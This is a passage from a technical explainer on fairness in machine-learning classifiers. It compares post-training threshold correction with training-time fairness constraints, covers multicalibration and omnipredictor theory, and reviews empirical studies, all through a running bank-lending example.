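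A model that doesn't use sex in its decisions is attractive where the law forbids treating men and women differently. In the running example, excluding sex doesn't reduce accuracy, because "predict X" already ignores it. But Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, showed that excluding the protected attribute can be a poor trade-off in other cases. They studied training methods that use the attribute to enforce equal selection rates but don't give it to the finished model.

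They proved that, for given selection rates in each group, no such model is more accurate than setting a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds select the people with the highest probability of success in each group. A model that isn't given the group has to infer it from other features, and it favors people whose features resemble those of the disadvantaged group.

In an artificial hiring example, past employers had hired on work experience alone, and women had less of it on average. The features also included hair length, which had played no part in hiring. A model trained with a fairness constraint brought the hiring rates of men and women close together by favoring long hair. It rejected several women with 12 or more years of experience because their hair was short, and it hired some less experienced men with long hair.

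Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern among about 9,000 applicants to a master's program at a large American university. To simulate past discrimination, they relabeled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. An unconstrained model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. Constrained training raised this to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. The constrained model rejected 43 students whom the unconstrained model had admitted. Five of them were women, and all five had features more typical of male applicants.

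*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes the incentive created when the constrained model favors applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones such as machine learning. A woman who wants to enter a male-dominated subfield is then worse off.

If the other features fully predict sex, a flexible enough model can infer it and apply a separate threshold to each sex anyway. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses sex openly.

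Their results concern equal selection rates and, as they note, don't directly apply to equal opportunity. But hiding sex from the model can also reduce accuracy under equalized odds, as in the earlier example where a signal of repayment was more reliable for one group than for the other.

### Training when data on sex are private or missing

Some lenders aren't allowed to collect the data that constrained training needs. Mozannar and colleagues point out that American credit card companies may not ask applicants about race, yet must show that their decisions don't discriminate. They studied a compromise in which each person gives a randomized answer, which is a form of local differential privacy. For example, people might report their true sex with probability 75% and the other sex with probability 25%. Each answer is at most three times as likely from one sex as from the other, so the lender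 never knows anyone's sex for certain.

If a model doesn't use reported sex and satisfies equalized odds exactly for the reported groups, it also does so for the true groups. But a small gap between the reported groups can mean a larger gap between the true ones. In the earlier example of a bank with 500 men and 500 women, following the payment record gives a true positive rate of 90% for men and 60% for women. A quarter of the people in each reported group belong to the other sex, so the measured rates are 82.5% for reported men and 67.5% for reported women. The measured gap is therefore 15 points, half the true gap of 30. Because the bank knows how often people give a false answer, it can recover the true rates by solving two equations for two unknowns.

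Correcting for the reported groups is more dangerous. To close the measured gap, the bank would flip about 23% of its decisions about people who report being men. The reported groups would then have equal error rates, so the bank would measure no gap, but the true positive rate would still be 76% for actual men and 59% for actual women.

Mozannar and colleagues therefore adapted the two-step procedure. The first step uses the reductions approach with the reported groups. The second solves a linear program that equalizes the estimated rates of the true groups, although it can use only reported sex. At this bank, the best such correction gives 57.3% accuracy, compared with 60% when the bank knows everyone's sex. On census data about income, the two-step version produced less discrimination than the first step alone at every level of privacy they tried, but was somewhat less accurate.

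They extended the first step to work when only some people disclose their group. The learner uses everyone's data to reduce mistakes, but it sets the penalties for unfairness using only violations among those who disclosed. This works for equalized odds if the decision to disclose depends only on group and outcome. But the bank can't take the second step if it never learns new applicants' groups.

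Privacy can also affect the whole dataset. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on artificial data generated under differential privacy and found that adjusting a model's outputs was the most reliable kind of intervention.

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) estimates group membership from the other features when no data on it exist. Its method first fits a statistical model that sorts people into hidden groups, then subtracts from each feature the part that the estimated group predicts. It trains a linear or logistic model on what is left, with a limit or penalty on how strongly the predictions depend on the estimated group. This reduces the overall link between predictions and group, so the method is closer to enforcing demographic parity than equalized odds.

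Lin and Booth also warn that selecting a small set of features can create or amplify disparities if it favors features that carry information about the group. The one-feature model that used sex instead of the payment record is an extreme case.

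## Can a model trained without a fairness rule be made safe to correct later?

In theory it can, if the bank first makes the score multicalibrated, meaning that it matches the observed frequency of positives within many overlapping subgroups as well as overall. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* that correcting such a score after training produces a model that comes close to the best fair model in a chosen class, even though the training includes no fairness requirement.

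### Calibrated for both sexes and still useless

The earlier score of 0.9 for every woman and 0.1 for every man is perfectly calibrated for each sex, yet correction reduces it to a constant predictor. The fault appears once the bank also looks at payment records:

| | Applicants | Repayers the score implies | Actual repayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, clean record | 370 | 333 | 360 |
| Women, flawed record | 130 | 117 | 90 |
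| Men, clean record | 130 | 13 | 40 |
| Men, flawed record | 370 | 37 | 10 |

Each row is off by 27 people, and the errors cancel within each sex.

Multicalibration rules out this kind of cancellation. The bank first draws up a list of subgroups, which may overlap. A score R with finitely many values is multicalibrated up to an error τ if, for every subgroup S on the list,

the sum over v of P(R = v, S)·| v − P(Y = 1 | R = v, S) | ≤ τ

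Here v runs over the values of the score. For the subgroup "men", the sum is 0. For the subgroup "flawed record", the score overestimates the number of repayers by 27 among the women and by 27 among the men. That is 54 people in 1,000, so the sum is 0.054.

### Repairing the score

The usual algorithm looks for a subgroup where the score is wrong, corrects it there and repeats. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it together with multicalibration in 2018. The version of Globus-Harris and colleagues has a stopping tolerance t:

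1. Round every score to the nearest multiple of t.
2. For each subgroup and each score value, find the gap between the score and the share who repay. Square the gap, multiply it by the share of the population concerned, and add up the results for each subgroup. Stop if every total is below t.
3. Otherwise, take the combination of subgroup and score value that contributes most. Replace its score with the share who repay, rounded as before, and return to step 2.

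Suppose the list contains women, men, clean records and flawed records, and t is 0.001. The algorithm then takes four rounds (the first two are tied and could come in either order, as could the last two):

| Round | Whose score changes | Old score | New score | Squared loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women, flawed record | 0.9 | 0.692 | 0.084 |
| 2 | Men, clean record | 0.1 | 0.308 | 0.079 |
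| 3 | Women, clean record | 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.077 |
| 4 | Men, flawed record | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.075 |

These are the four optimal scores. Thresholds of 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men would already recover "predict X" after the second round.

The algorithm stops after at most 4/t² rounds (4 million here), because each round lowers the squared loss by at least t²/4 and the loss starts no higher than 1. The final score is multicalibrated up to an error of √t.

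### Matching the best fair model in a class

The bank now has to decide which subgroups to put on the list. Let H be the class of yes-or-no models that it wants to match, such as all linear models. Globus-Harris and colleagues require multicalibration on

- each protected group
- the people whom each model in H approves
- the members of each protected group whom each model in H approves

If the protected groups overlap, the score must also be calibrated on the people the correction might approve. For separate groups, such as men and women, this follows from the first condition.

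If all of this holds up to an error τ, their Theorem 4 states that

error of the corrected model ≤ error of the best fair model in H + 5τ + 4√τ

To see why the conditions matter, suppose the bank judges "predict X" by its scores instead of by actual outcomes. With the scores 0.9 and 0.1, it would expect 50 women to default, 37 of them with clean records. It would therefore estimate the false positive rate at 74% for women and, by the same method, 26% for men, when the true rate is 20% for both. It would also estimate the rule's accuracy at 69% instead of 80%, so it would wrongly conclude that the best fair rule is unfair and less accurate than it is.

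A score calibrated on women with clean records and on men with clean records gives the right figures. The correction picks the rule with the lowest estimated error among those that appear fair, so its estimated error is no higher than that of the best fair model in H. Because the score is also calibrated on the people the chosen rule approves, the rule's true error is close to the estimate.

The correction uses scores in place of outcomes, so the bank needs only a sample of applicants and doesn't have to know whether they repaid. Learning the score takes more data and computation. Globus-Harris and colleagues find that, if H and the set of groups are not too complex, it takes about as much of both as one run of fair training. The bank can then reuse the score if it tightens, loosens or replaces the fairness requirement, whereas with the reductions approach it would have to start again.

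The guarantee does not cover equalized odds as a whole. The main theorem equalizes only false positive rates, and an appendix treats false negative rates, overall error rates and approval rates one at a time. (This makes no difference in the running example, because "predict X" is also the most accurate rule with equal false positive rates.) The theorem also multiplies each group's gap by the share of the population that belongs to the group and defaults. Women who default are 5% of applicants, so a limit of 0.01 on the multiplied gap would let the women's false positive rate differ from the overall rate by 20 percentage points.

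The bound on the error is also loose. In the running example, it guarantees better-than-chance accuracy only if τ is below about 0.005. With τ at 0.0001, it allows a loss of four points, and the formula for the number of correction rounds gives about 250 billion. Each round takes little compute, since it only resets thresholds and trains nothing, and in practice far fewer rounds are enough. On census data from Pennsylvania, Globus-Harris and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds with overlapping groups defined by gender and race. They allowed a weighted gap of 0.01 and got 0.0098, with an error rate of 19.9%. Their base model was an ordinary set of boosted decision trees that had not been multicalibrated.

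### One weight per group

A bank that compares ten overlapping groups could divide its applicants into as many as 1,024 combinations and set a threshold for each. Globus-Harris and colleagues showed that ten numbers are enough. Each group g has a weight λ(g), and the best correction for false positive rates approves an applicant if

R > (1 + s)/(2 + s), where s = the sum over g of λ(g)·(m(g) − β(g))

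Here m(g) is 1 if the applicant belongs to the group and 0 if not, and β(g) is the group's share of all defaulters. (The inequality reverses if 2 + s is negative.)

In the running example, women are 10% of defaulters. A weight of 7 for women and 0 for men gives s = 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 for women and s = −7 × 0.1 = −0.7 for men. The thresholds are then 0.88 for women and 0.23 for men, which again produce "predict X".

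### One score for many requirements

Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022) independently reached a similar result in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*, and theirs does cover equalized odds. An omnipredictor is a single score that can be turned into near-optimal decisions for any loss function in a large family, without retraining. Hu and colleagues extended the idea to constrained problems, such as those with a limited budget or a fairness requirement.

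To use an omnipredictor, the bank assumes that each real applicant repays with a probability equal to their score, and finds the decisions that would then be best under whatever constraints apply. The score is an omnipredictor up to an error e if, on the real population, those decisions have a loss at most e higher than that of the best rule in H that meets the constraints, and violate each constraint by at most e.

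For equalized odds, the score must be both calibrated and multiaccurate within each protected group, with an error of at most e/6 for each condition. Multiaccuracy requires that among the people in a group whom a model in H approves, the average score match the share who repay. It is weaker than multicalibration because it doesn't have to hold at each score value separately. The scores 0.9 and 0.1 are calibrated within each group but fail multiaccuracy by the same 0.054 as before. Hu and colleagues also give counterexamples in which accuracy on each model's approvals overall, without dividing them by group, is not enough.

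Hu and colleagues' bound is proportional to the calibration error, while the one from Globus-Harris and colleagues grows with its square root. Making the guaranteed loss ten times smaller therefore requires a calibration error ten times smaller under the first bound and about a hundred times smaller under the second. But Hu and colleagues assume that protected groups don't overlap, so a bank with ten overlapping groups would have to treat every combination as a separate group. Small groups are also a problem. To keep the women's false positive rate within one point of the overall rate when women who default are 5% of applicants, e must be 0.0005, and each condition must hold to within about 0.00008.

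### How errors in the score reach the decisions

Real scores meet these conditions only roughly. Xian and Zhao worked out what happens when their method, LinearPost, starts from imperfect estimates of the probability that a label is wrong and the probability that an applicant belongs to each group.

Errors of the first kind do limited damage. If the group probabilities are exact, the corrected model's error rate rises by at most twice the average error in the score. Errors of the second kind can do much more. Let c be the permitted gap, and let e now be the average error in the group probabilities, relative to the size of the group, for the group where it is largest. If the first kind of estimate is exact, then

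rise in the error rate ≤ 2e/(c + e)

actual gap ≤ c + e

With e at 0.01, the first bound allows these losses:

| Permitted gap | Largest loss of accuracy under the bound |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 9.5 points |
| 5 points | 33 points |
| 1 point | 100 points |

Because the bank measures gaps with slightly wrong group probabilities, the best fair model may appear to have a gap of c + e instead of c. The bank can bring the measured gap back down to c by replacing a share e/(c + e) of the model's decisions with those of a constant predictor. This share is small when c is much larger than e and reaches half when they are equal. Xian and Zhao constructed a case, for equal approval rates, in which the loss grows this fast, so a better proof could improve the bound only by a constant factor.

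Under equalized odds, the two kinds of error are linked because the groups depend on the outcome, which the bank has to estimate from the score. The scores 0.9 and 0.1 are wrong by 0.108 on average. If that affected only the first kind of estimate, the corrected model would be at most 21.6 points less accurate than the best fair rule. The actual gap is 30 points because the same mistakes also distort the group probabilities. For women who would default, e is 1.08, so the bound does not limit the loss.

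Fairness is easier to ensure than accuracy. Xian and Zhao proved that the corrected model stays within the permitted gap if the group probabilities are right on average among all the people with the same estimates. The scores 0.9 and 0.1 pass this test, and correcting them is perfectly fair because it gives everyone the same chance of a loan. Protecting accuracy as well requires a score that is also right on subgroups it doesn't yet distinguish.

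A tighter tolerance also requires more data. When the bank sets the correction's weights using a sample of N applicants, part of the possible loss is proportional to 1/(c·P·√N), where c is the permitted gap and P is the smallest group's share of the population. Cutting the permitted gap from 20 points to 5 therefore requires 16 times as many applicants to keep that part of the loss the same.

### What multicalibration costs

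*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) established, up to logarithmic factors, how much data multicalibration needs in the worst case. Reaching a calibration error of τ takes on the order of 1/τ³ cases if the list of subgroups may grow as τ shrinks, while ordinary calibration takes 1/τ². Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 requires about a million cases for multicalibration and ten thousand for ordinary calibration. The 2018 algorithm was guaranteed to reach an error of τ with 1/τ⁷ cases, which is 100 trillion for an error of 0.01.

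If the list of subgroups is short and fixed, 1/τ² is enough for multicalibration too. The subgroups divide the population into a fixed number of cells, so the bank can measure the repayment rate in each. The running example has four cells. But the number of cells can double with every subgroup added, and the list is rarely short if it includes the approvals of every model in H.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies have made little use of multicalibration because existing methods require users to name every subgroup, run slowly on large datasets and sometimes make predictions worse. The paper's method, which Meta uses on hundreds of models, needs only a list of features. It trains boosted decision trees on those features and the existing score to find regions where the score is off. It then repeats this with the improved score until the loss on separate validation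 data stops falling.

On 11 public datasets, MCGrad lowered the multicalibration error by an average of 56%, measured over many automatically generated subgroups, while the 2018 algorithm lowered it by 1.4%. On a short list of named subgroups, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad and 36% for the 2018 algorithm, although only the 2018 algorithm was given the list. In live tests at Meta, 24 of 27 models performed significantly better with MCGrad than with Platt scaling, a simple standard way to recalibrate scores. Tax and colleagues measured calibration and predictive performance, but not how accurate a model remains after correction for equalized odds.

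Some models may need little correction. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that ordinary training on tabular data sometimes produces a low multicalibration error, although a separate correction step generally lowers it further.

### What the bank still has to do during training

These results show that a bank can choose the fairness rule after training. But it has to choose in advance which groups and which class of models the score should work for, and it needs past applicants' features and outcomes to check the score. A bank that only minimizes the average loss may end up with 0.9 and 0.1.

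The results also don't contradict the examples of Woodworth and colleagues. Among models that may use only one feature, the best fair one predicts from the payment record. A score calibrated on women with clean records and on women with flawed ones has to depend on both sex and record, and no one-feature model does. The repair works by producing a model outside the hypothesis class. If the bank has to stay within the class, for example because a regulator demands a very simple model, it may not be able to achieve multicalibration.

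The computational obstacle also remains. Woodworth and colleagues based their hardness result on the problem of beating chance when some unknown linear rule is more than 90% accurate. A score that is multicalibrated on the approvals of every linear rule would solve this problem, because approving everyone who scores above 0.5 would do about as well as the best linear rule. So if the problem has no fast algorithm, neither does multicalibration for linear models in the worst case. The difficulty lies in step 2 of the repair, where the bank has to search an enormous list for a subgroup with a wrong score.

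Multicalibration doesn't help a customer whose vendor supplies only the labels of "predict A". From past outcomes, the customer can work out that 90% of people labeled yes repay and 10% of people labeled no do, and can replace the labels with these scores. These scores pass every calibration check that uses only the label and the applicant's sex, but correcting them still leaves 50% accuracy. The customer would still have to collect the payment records and train a second model, as with the auxiliary model of Chen and colleagues.

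## Does the collapse happen with real data?

Cruz and Hardt (2023) saw no collapse in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, for which they trained 11,000 models on census and health data. Correcting their most accurate model after training matched or beat every other method they tried. Later studies report some large losses after correction, but most have other causes. Few tests cover the conditions in which theory predicts a collapse.

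### Comparing methods on equal terms

Many papers had reported that more elaborate methods beat post hoc correction. Cruz and Hardt argue that two flaws distorted these comparisons. First, the methods started from different models, so one could look better only because its underlying model was more accurate. Second, training-time methods usually leave a small gap in error rates between groups, while the standard correction closes the gap completely and therefore loses more accuracy.

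To fix the second flaw, they developed a relaxed correction, which lets the groups' error rates differ by up to r. A linear program chooses a pair of error rates for each group from those its scores can achieve, maximizing accuracy while keeping the groups within r of each other on both rates. Allowing a small difference can also make coin tosses unnecessary, as five percentage points did in one of their examples. But it barely helps a model that lacks the payment record. Among the bank's 1,000 applicants, allowing a difference of five percentage points raises the accuracy of a corrected "predict A" from 50% to only 52%. Correcting the four optimal scores with the same allowance gives 80.5%.

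Cruz and Hardt addressed the first flaw with "unprocessing", which is roughly correction in reverse. They took any model, including one trained to be fair, and reset the threshold for each group to make the model as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. For example, unprocessing "predict X" means approving every woman and rejecting every man, which gives "predict A" again, with an accuracy of 90%. After unprocessing, they could compare all models without a fairness limit and then correct any of them to the same allowed gap.

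### Correcting the most accurate of 1,000 models

In their main experiments, Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. The tasks include predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. The protected attribute is race, divided into four groups. Cruz and Hardt also repeated the five tasks with only the two largest groups and added one task from a survey of health care use, for a total of 11 tasks on six datasets.

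For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models, 50 versions of each of 20 methods. Four of the methods are ordinary learning algorithms: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient-boosted decision trees. The other 16 combine these with fairness methods that act before or during training, including the reductions approach. Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one on validation data. They then corrected it for a range of allowed gaps and compared the results with the original 1,000 models on new data.

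At every allowed gap, the corrected versions of this single model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. Cruz and Hardt write that the counterexamples of Woodworth and colleagues don't seem to arise in these datasets, perhaps because gradient boosting produces scores close to the Bayes optimal ones. Correction also took little compute, whereas training with the reductions approach took about ten times as long as ordinary gradient boosting.

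On three of the five census tasks with four groups, however, the most accurate model came not from ordinary training but from a fairness method whose effect Cruz and Hardt had undone by unprocessing. Two of these models used a step that removes correlations between the features and race, and the third came from a grid search over fairness penalties. Cruz and Hardt infer that the fairness methods had found more accurate scores, possibly because they use more computing time. So for those three tasks, the main result doesn't show that training for accuracy alone is enough.

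Nor does choosing the most accurate model protect against a collapse in general. In the running example, three very different scores tie for first place:

| Score | Accuracy after unprocessing | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Four optimal probabilities | 90% | 80% |
| Payment record alone | 90% | 80% |
| Sex alone | 90% | 50% |

Cruz and Hardt's procedure could pick any of the three. Its success on every real task depended on the data, in which the best scores evidently separated likely from unlikely positives within each group.

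The conditions also suited correction. The samples were very large, the models supplied scores, and the most accurate model on each census task used gradient boosting. On the two tasks that Cruz and Hardt discuss in most detail, no logistic regression model came close to combining high accuracy with a small gap. Their main comparison is therefore little help to a developer who has to use a simple model and is deciding whether to make it fair during training or afterwards.

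### When training-time methods come out ahead

Xian and Zhao got more mixed results when they compared three corrections, including their own LinearPost, with two training-time methods, the reductions approach and adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict people's groups from the first network's internal features, while the first learns to prevent this. The data covered income, reoffending and occupations.

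The training-time methods could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases couldn't make the gaps between groups as small as correction could. Xian and Zhao think this is mainly because the training problems are hard to solve. The reductions approach has to train many models, and they stopped it after 50 rounds. Adversarial training is unstable because its two networks are trained on conflicting objectives. LinearPost only has to solve a linear program.

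Two features of the design may explain why the training-time methods did better here than in Cruz and Hardt's study. No method was given a person's group at the time of decision, so the corrections had to estimate it. The training-time methods also trained on the data that the corrections needed for their second step. On the two smallest datasets, this gave them twice as many training examples as the base model. A developer with a fixed amount of data faces the same trade-off, but this disadvantage differs from the one in Woodworth and colleagues' examples, where even unlimited data would not help.

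### Large losses with other causes

Narla ran Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations, which covered lending, law school, health care, criminal justice and other areas. The largest reported loss of accuracy was 15.9 percentage points on law school records, where a gradient boosting model's accuracy at predicting who would pass the bar exam fell from 91.0% to 75.1%. Logistic regression lost 14.8 points on the same data, and a random forest lost only 1.0.

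These losses come from enforcing demographic parity, not equalized odds, and they also include the effect of switching to a different accuracy measure. The uncorrected models used their default threshold, which suits ordinary accuracy, but Narla set the correction to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of real negatives that the model labels negative. Balanced accuracy gives both outcomes equal weight even if one is rare.

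Suppose 90% of candidates pass the exam, and one candidate has an 80% chance of passing. Predicting a pass is best for ordinary accuracy, but predicting a fail is best for balanced accuracy because this candidate is less likely to pass than average. Optimizing for balanced accuracy therefore lowers ordinary accuracy even without a fairness rule.

On data from Lending Club, an online lender, gradient boosting predicted default for under 4% of borrowers before correction. After correction, it predicted default for about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Narla notes that the study didn't include an uncorrected model tuned for balanced accuracy, which would be needed to separate the effect of the correction from the effect of the tuning.

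Narla reports that correcting for equalized odds reduced gradient boosting's largest gap in error rates on the law school data from 52.8 points to 0.7. On agricultural loans, correction raised the gap from 7.3 points to 17.7.

Requiring several kinds of fairness at once can also reduce accuracy. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, corrected a neural network on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and on census data about income. They chose a target point for each group in the plot of false and true positive rates, then randomized the network's decisions to reach it. The groups had to have the same share of positive labels, true positive rate, false positive rate and precision (the share of positive labels that are right), each to within five points.

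| Accuracy | COMPAS | Census income |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 79% |
| Corrected for all four requirements | 61% | 69% |
| Best possible correction of the same scores | 62% | 69% |
| LinearPost, equalized odds only | 67% | 78% |

LinearPost lost only about one point, though on COMPAS it left a nine-point gap in true positive rates. The much larger loss in the second row comes from requiring both equal error rates and equal shares of positive labels. These requirements conflict when groups differ in their share of real positives, and a five-point allowance eases the conflict only somewhat.

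Jiang and Dobriban calculated the third row by using the test data to choose the best correction. It shows that their method made close to the best use of these scores. But it doesn't show how well a new model could have done with the original features, so we don't know how much of the loss was avoidable.

Another correction method in the same comparison averaged 50% accuracy on COMPAS, which looks like a collapse. The base model's scores probably didn't cause this, since Jiang and Dobriban's method reached 61% under the same four requirements.

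### A college that can't retrain its model

Many colleges buy "early warning systems" that predict which students are at risk of not finishing their programs. The vendor controls the model, and the college can usually adjust only its outputs. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in *Fairness Theatre*, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario.

The researchers trained gradient boosting models as a stand-in for the vendor's system and tested six post hoc methods that could not inspect or retrain those models. Five of the methods used only scores, group labels and past outcomes, and the sixth also used the college's data on students' features. A positive label means the model predicts that the student will succeed, so advisers contact students with negative labels.

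One result resembles the collapse in the theorem. The researchers adapted the bias-score method of Chen and colleagues, and when they set it to keep the gap between domestic and international students within five points, it labeled every student negative.

The fairness criterion for this run was probably equal opportunity, though McConvey and colleagues don't name it directly. In their discussion, they call it "the same strict constraint" that they had applied to gender, which was equal opportunity. This isn't certain, because according to their appendix they tried demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds for each attribute.

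Whichever criterion it was, the cause was different from the one in the theorem, because the college's scores were informative within both groups. In a separate experiment, McConvey and colleagues in effect raised the threshold for international students from 0.5 to 0.6. Doing only that, and leaving domestic students alone, would have met the five-point limit for both error rates:

| | FPR | TPR |
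|---|---|---|
| Domestic students, threshold 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.921 |
| International students, threshold 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.981 |
| International students, threshold 0.6 | 0.462 | 0.957 |

Overall accuracy would have stayed at about 84%. Labeling everyone negative is right for only about 26% of students, while labeling everyone positive is equally fair and right for about 74%.

The five-point limit that McConvey and colleagues describe as infeasible for these two groups seems to be infeasible only under their adaptation of the method. Unlike the original, their adaptation estimated each student's group from the score alone instead of from the features, and used a single bias score even for equalized odds.

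A less conspicuous result comes closer to a real collapse. The same method also had to bring the gap in true positive rates between genders within five points, and it did so by giving almost everyone a positive label:

| | FPR | TPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, before | 0.561 | 0.966 | 70% |
| Women, after | 0.837 | 0.998 | 58% |
| Men, before | 0.406 | 0.931 | 76% |
| Men, after | 0.734 | 0.995 | 63% |

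Ordinary accuracy fell only from 84% to 79%, but the model lost about half its ability to tell successful students from struggling ones, and advisers would have missed many more students who needed help. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for changes like this, which improve the reported fairness figures while the errors that students experience stay the same or get worse.

The gap between women and men had been only 3.5 points, already within the limit. The damage probably came from a third category, students with a non-binary or unknown gender, who had a true positive rate of 67% and made up 42 of the 42,138 students in the test data. If so, correcting for those 42 students made predictions worse for almost everyone else, and a method that could set a separate threshold for them would have avoided most of the harm.

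Other methods failed for simpler reasons. Two assumed that the smaller group was the disadvantaged one and so favored international students, whom the model already labeled positive more often. One of these raised the false positive rate for international students from 56.3% to 77.3%. Another method labeled about half of each group negative, which would have given advisers far more students than they could see.

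None of the six methods was Hardt and colleagues' correction, and the study included no model trained under a fairness constraint. The study is good evidence that a vendor's customers can do harm by using the wrong method, but it doesn't measure what they lose by correcting a model after training instead of constraining it during training.

### Which conditions remain untested?

Theory gives the most reason to expect a collapse when a correction uses only hard labels. *Where to Intervene?*, the benchmark on artificial data generated under differential privacy, comes closest to testing this case. It tests AIF360's hard-label linear program with logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting on three real datasets and one simulated one, repeating each experiment 20 times.

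The linear program consistently reduced the gaps between groups and, on several datasets, kept accuracy close to that of the uncorrected model. The researchers then compared the best method of each kind. The better of the linear program and another method that adjusts outputs won 79% of 11,088 matched comparisons with methods that act during training, and 73% of those with methods that act before training.

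These win rates can't rule out a collapse, because they combine accuracy and fairness in one score, with 0 as the best value. When the score uses accuracy and the gap in true positive rates, it is

√(½·(1 − accuracy)² + ½·gap²)

In the running example, "predict A" scores 0.71 and the constant predictor left after correction scores 0.35, so by this measure the collapse counts as a large improvement. "Predict X" scores 0.14. The benchmark also didn't measure gaps in false positive rates, so it didn't fully test equalized odds.

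Several of the studies include logistic regression, but none examines a very simple model that has to choose between a few features, as in Woodworth and colleagues' second example. A bank's short scorecard is closer to that example than to the models in Cruz and Hardt's experiments.

The evidence on small groups mostly concerns their effect on measured gaps in error rates. Narla's COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Before correction, gradient boosting's largest gap was 100 percentage points with these groups included and 29.6 without them.

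The only test on text is Xian and Zhao's. They fine-tuned BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from a short biography, with gender as the protected attribute. They report that correction reached smaller gaps than training-time methods in most cases, particularly on tasks with more than two classes, such as this one.

None of these six studies tested images, and Cruz and Hardt leave images and text to future work. Chen and colleagues' earlier experiments on photographs of faces suggest that some of the lost accuracy may be avoidable, since a method that used the photograph again was more accurate than Hardt and colleagues' correction. The six studies also didn't test classifiers built on large generative language models. Such a classifier may return only a yes or a no, in which case its user would be in the same position as a bank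 that receives only hard labels.

### What to measure before and after correcting

A bank can check whether a collapse is likely before it corrects the model. It needs the model's outputs for past applicants and those applicants' groups and outcomes, but not their features.

With hard labels, the bank calculates each group's signal (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate). With scores, it uses the threshold that gives each group its strongest signal. Balanced accuracy after correction can't exceed one half plus half of the weakest group's signal, so a signal near zero in any group is a warning sign of a collapse. In the college's data, the signal was 0.48 for domestic students at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.50 for international students at 0.6, so the scores didn't force a collapse.

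Overall measures of quality can't replace this check. The earlier score of 0.9 for every woman and 0.1 for every man has an AUC of 0.90 across all 1,000 applicants but only 0.5 within each sex.

The check's reliability is limited by the size of the smallest group, the 42 students with a non-binary or unknown gender, of whom 18 succeeded and 24 did not. Their signal was 0.375, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.66. The model may therefore be quite useful for these students or nearly useless, and the college would need more cases to find out.

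It is also worth checking that there is a gap to close. Under demographic parity, Narla's corrections made the gap larger in three of the four cases where it had started below five points. They reduced it in nine of the 14 cases where it had started above 20 points, or in 13 of the 14 ignoring groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data.

The bank should set the correction's thresholds on applicants who were not in the model's training data. Narla set them on the training data, which the random forests had nearly memorized. Doing so on a small dataset of school students increased the random forest's gap under demographic parity from 23.5 to 36.3 points. Setting the thresholds on held-out students instead reduced it to 0.7 points.

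After correction, the bank should measure balanced accuracy on new cases and compare it with the uncorrected model's. A constant predictor always has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however rare the outcome, so a collapse is visible even when most cases have the same outcome. In the earlier hospital example, ordinary accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, but balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 50%.
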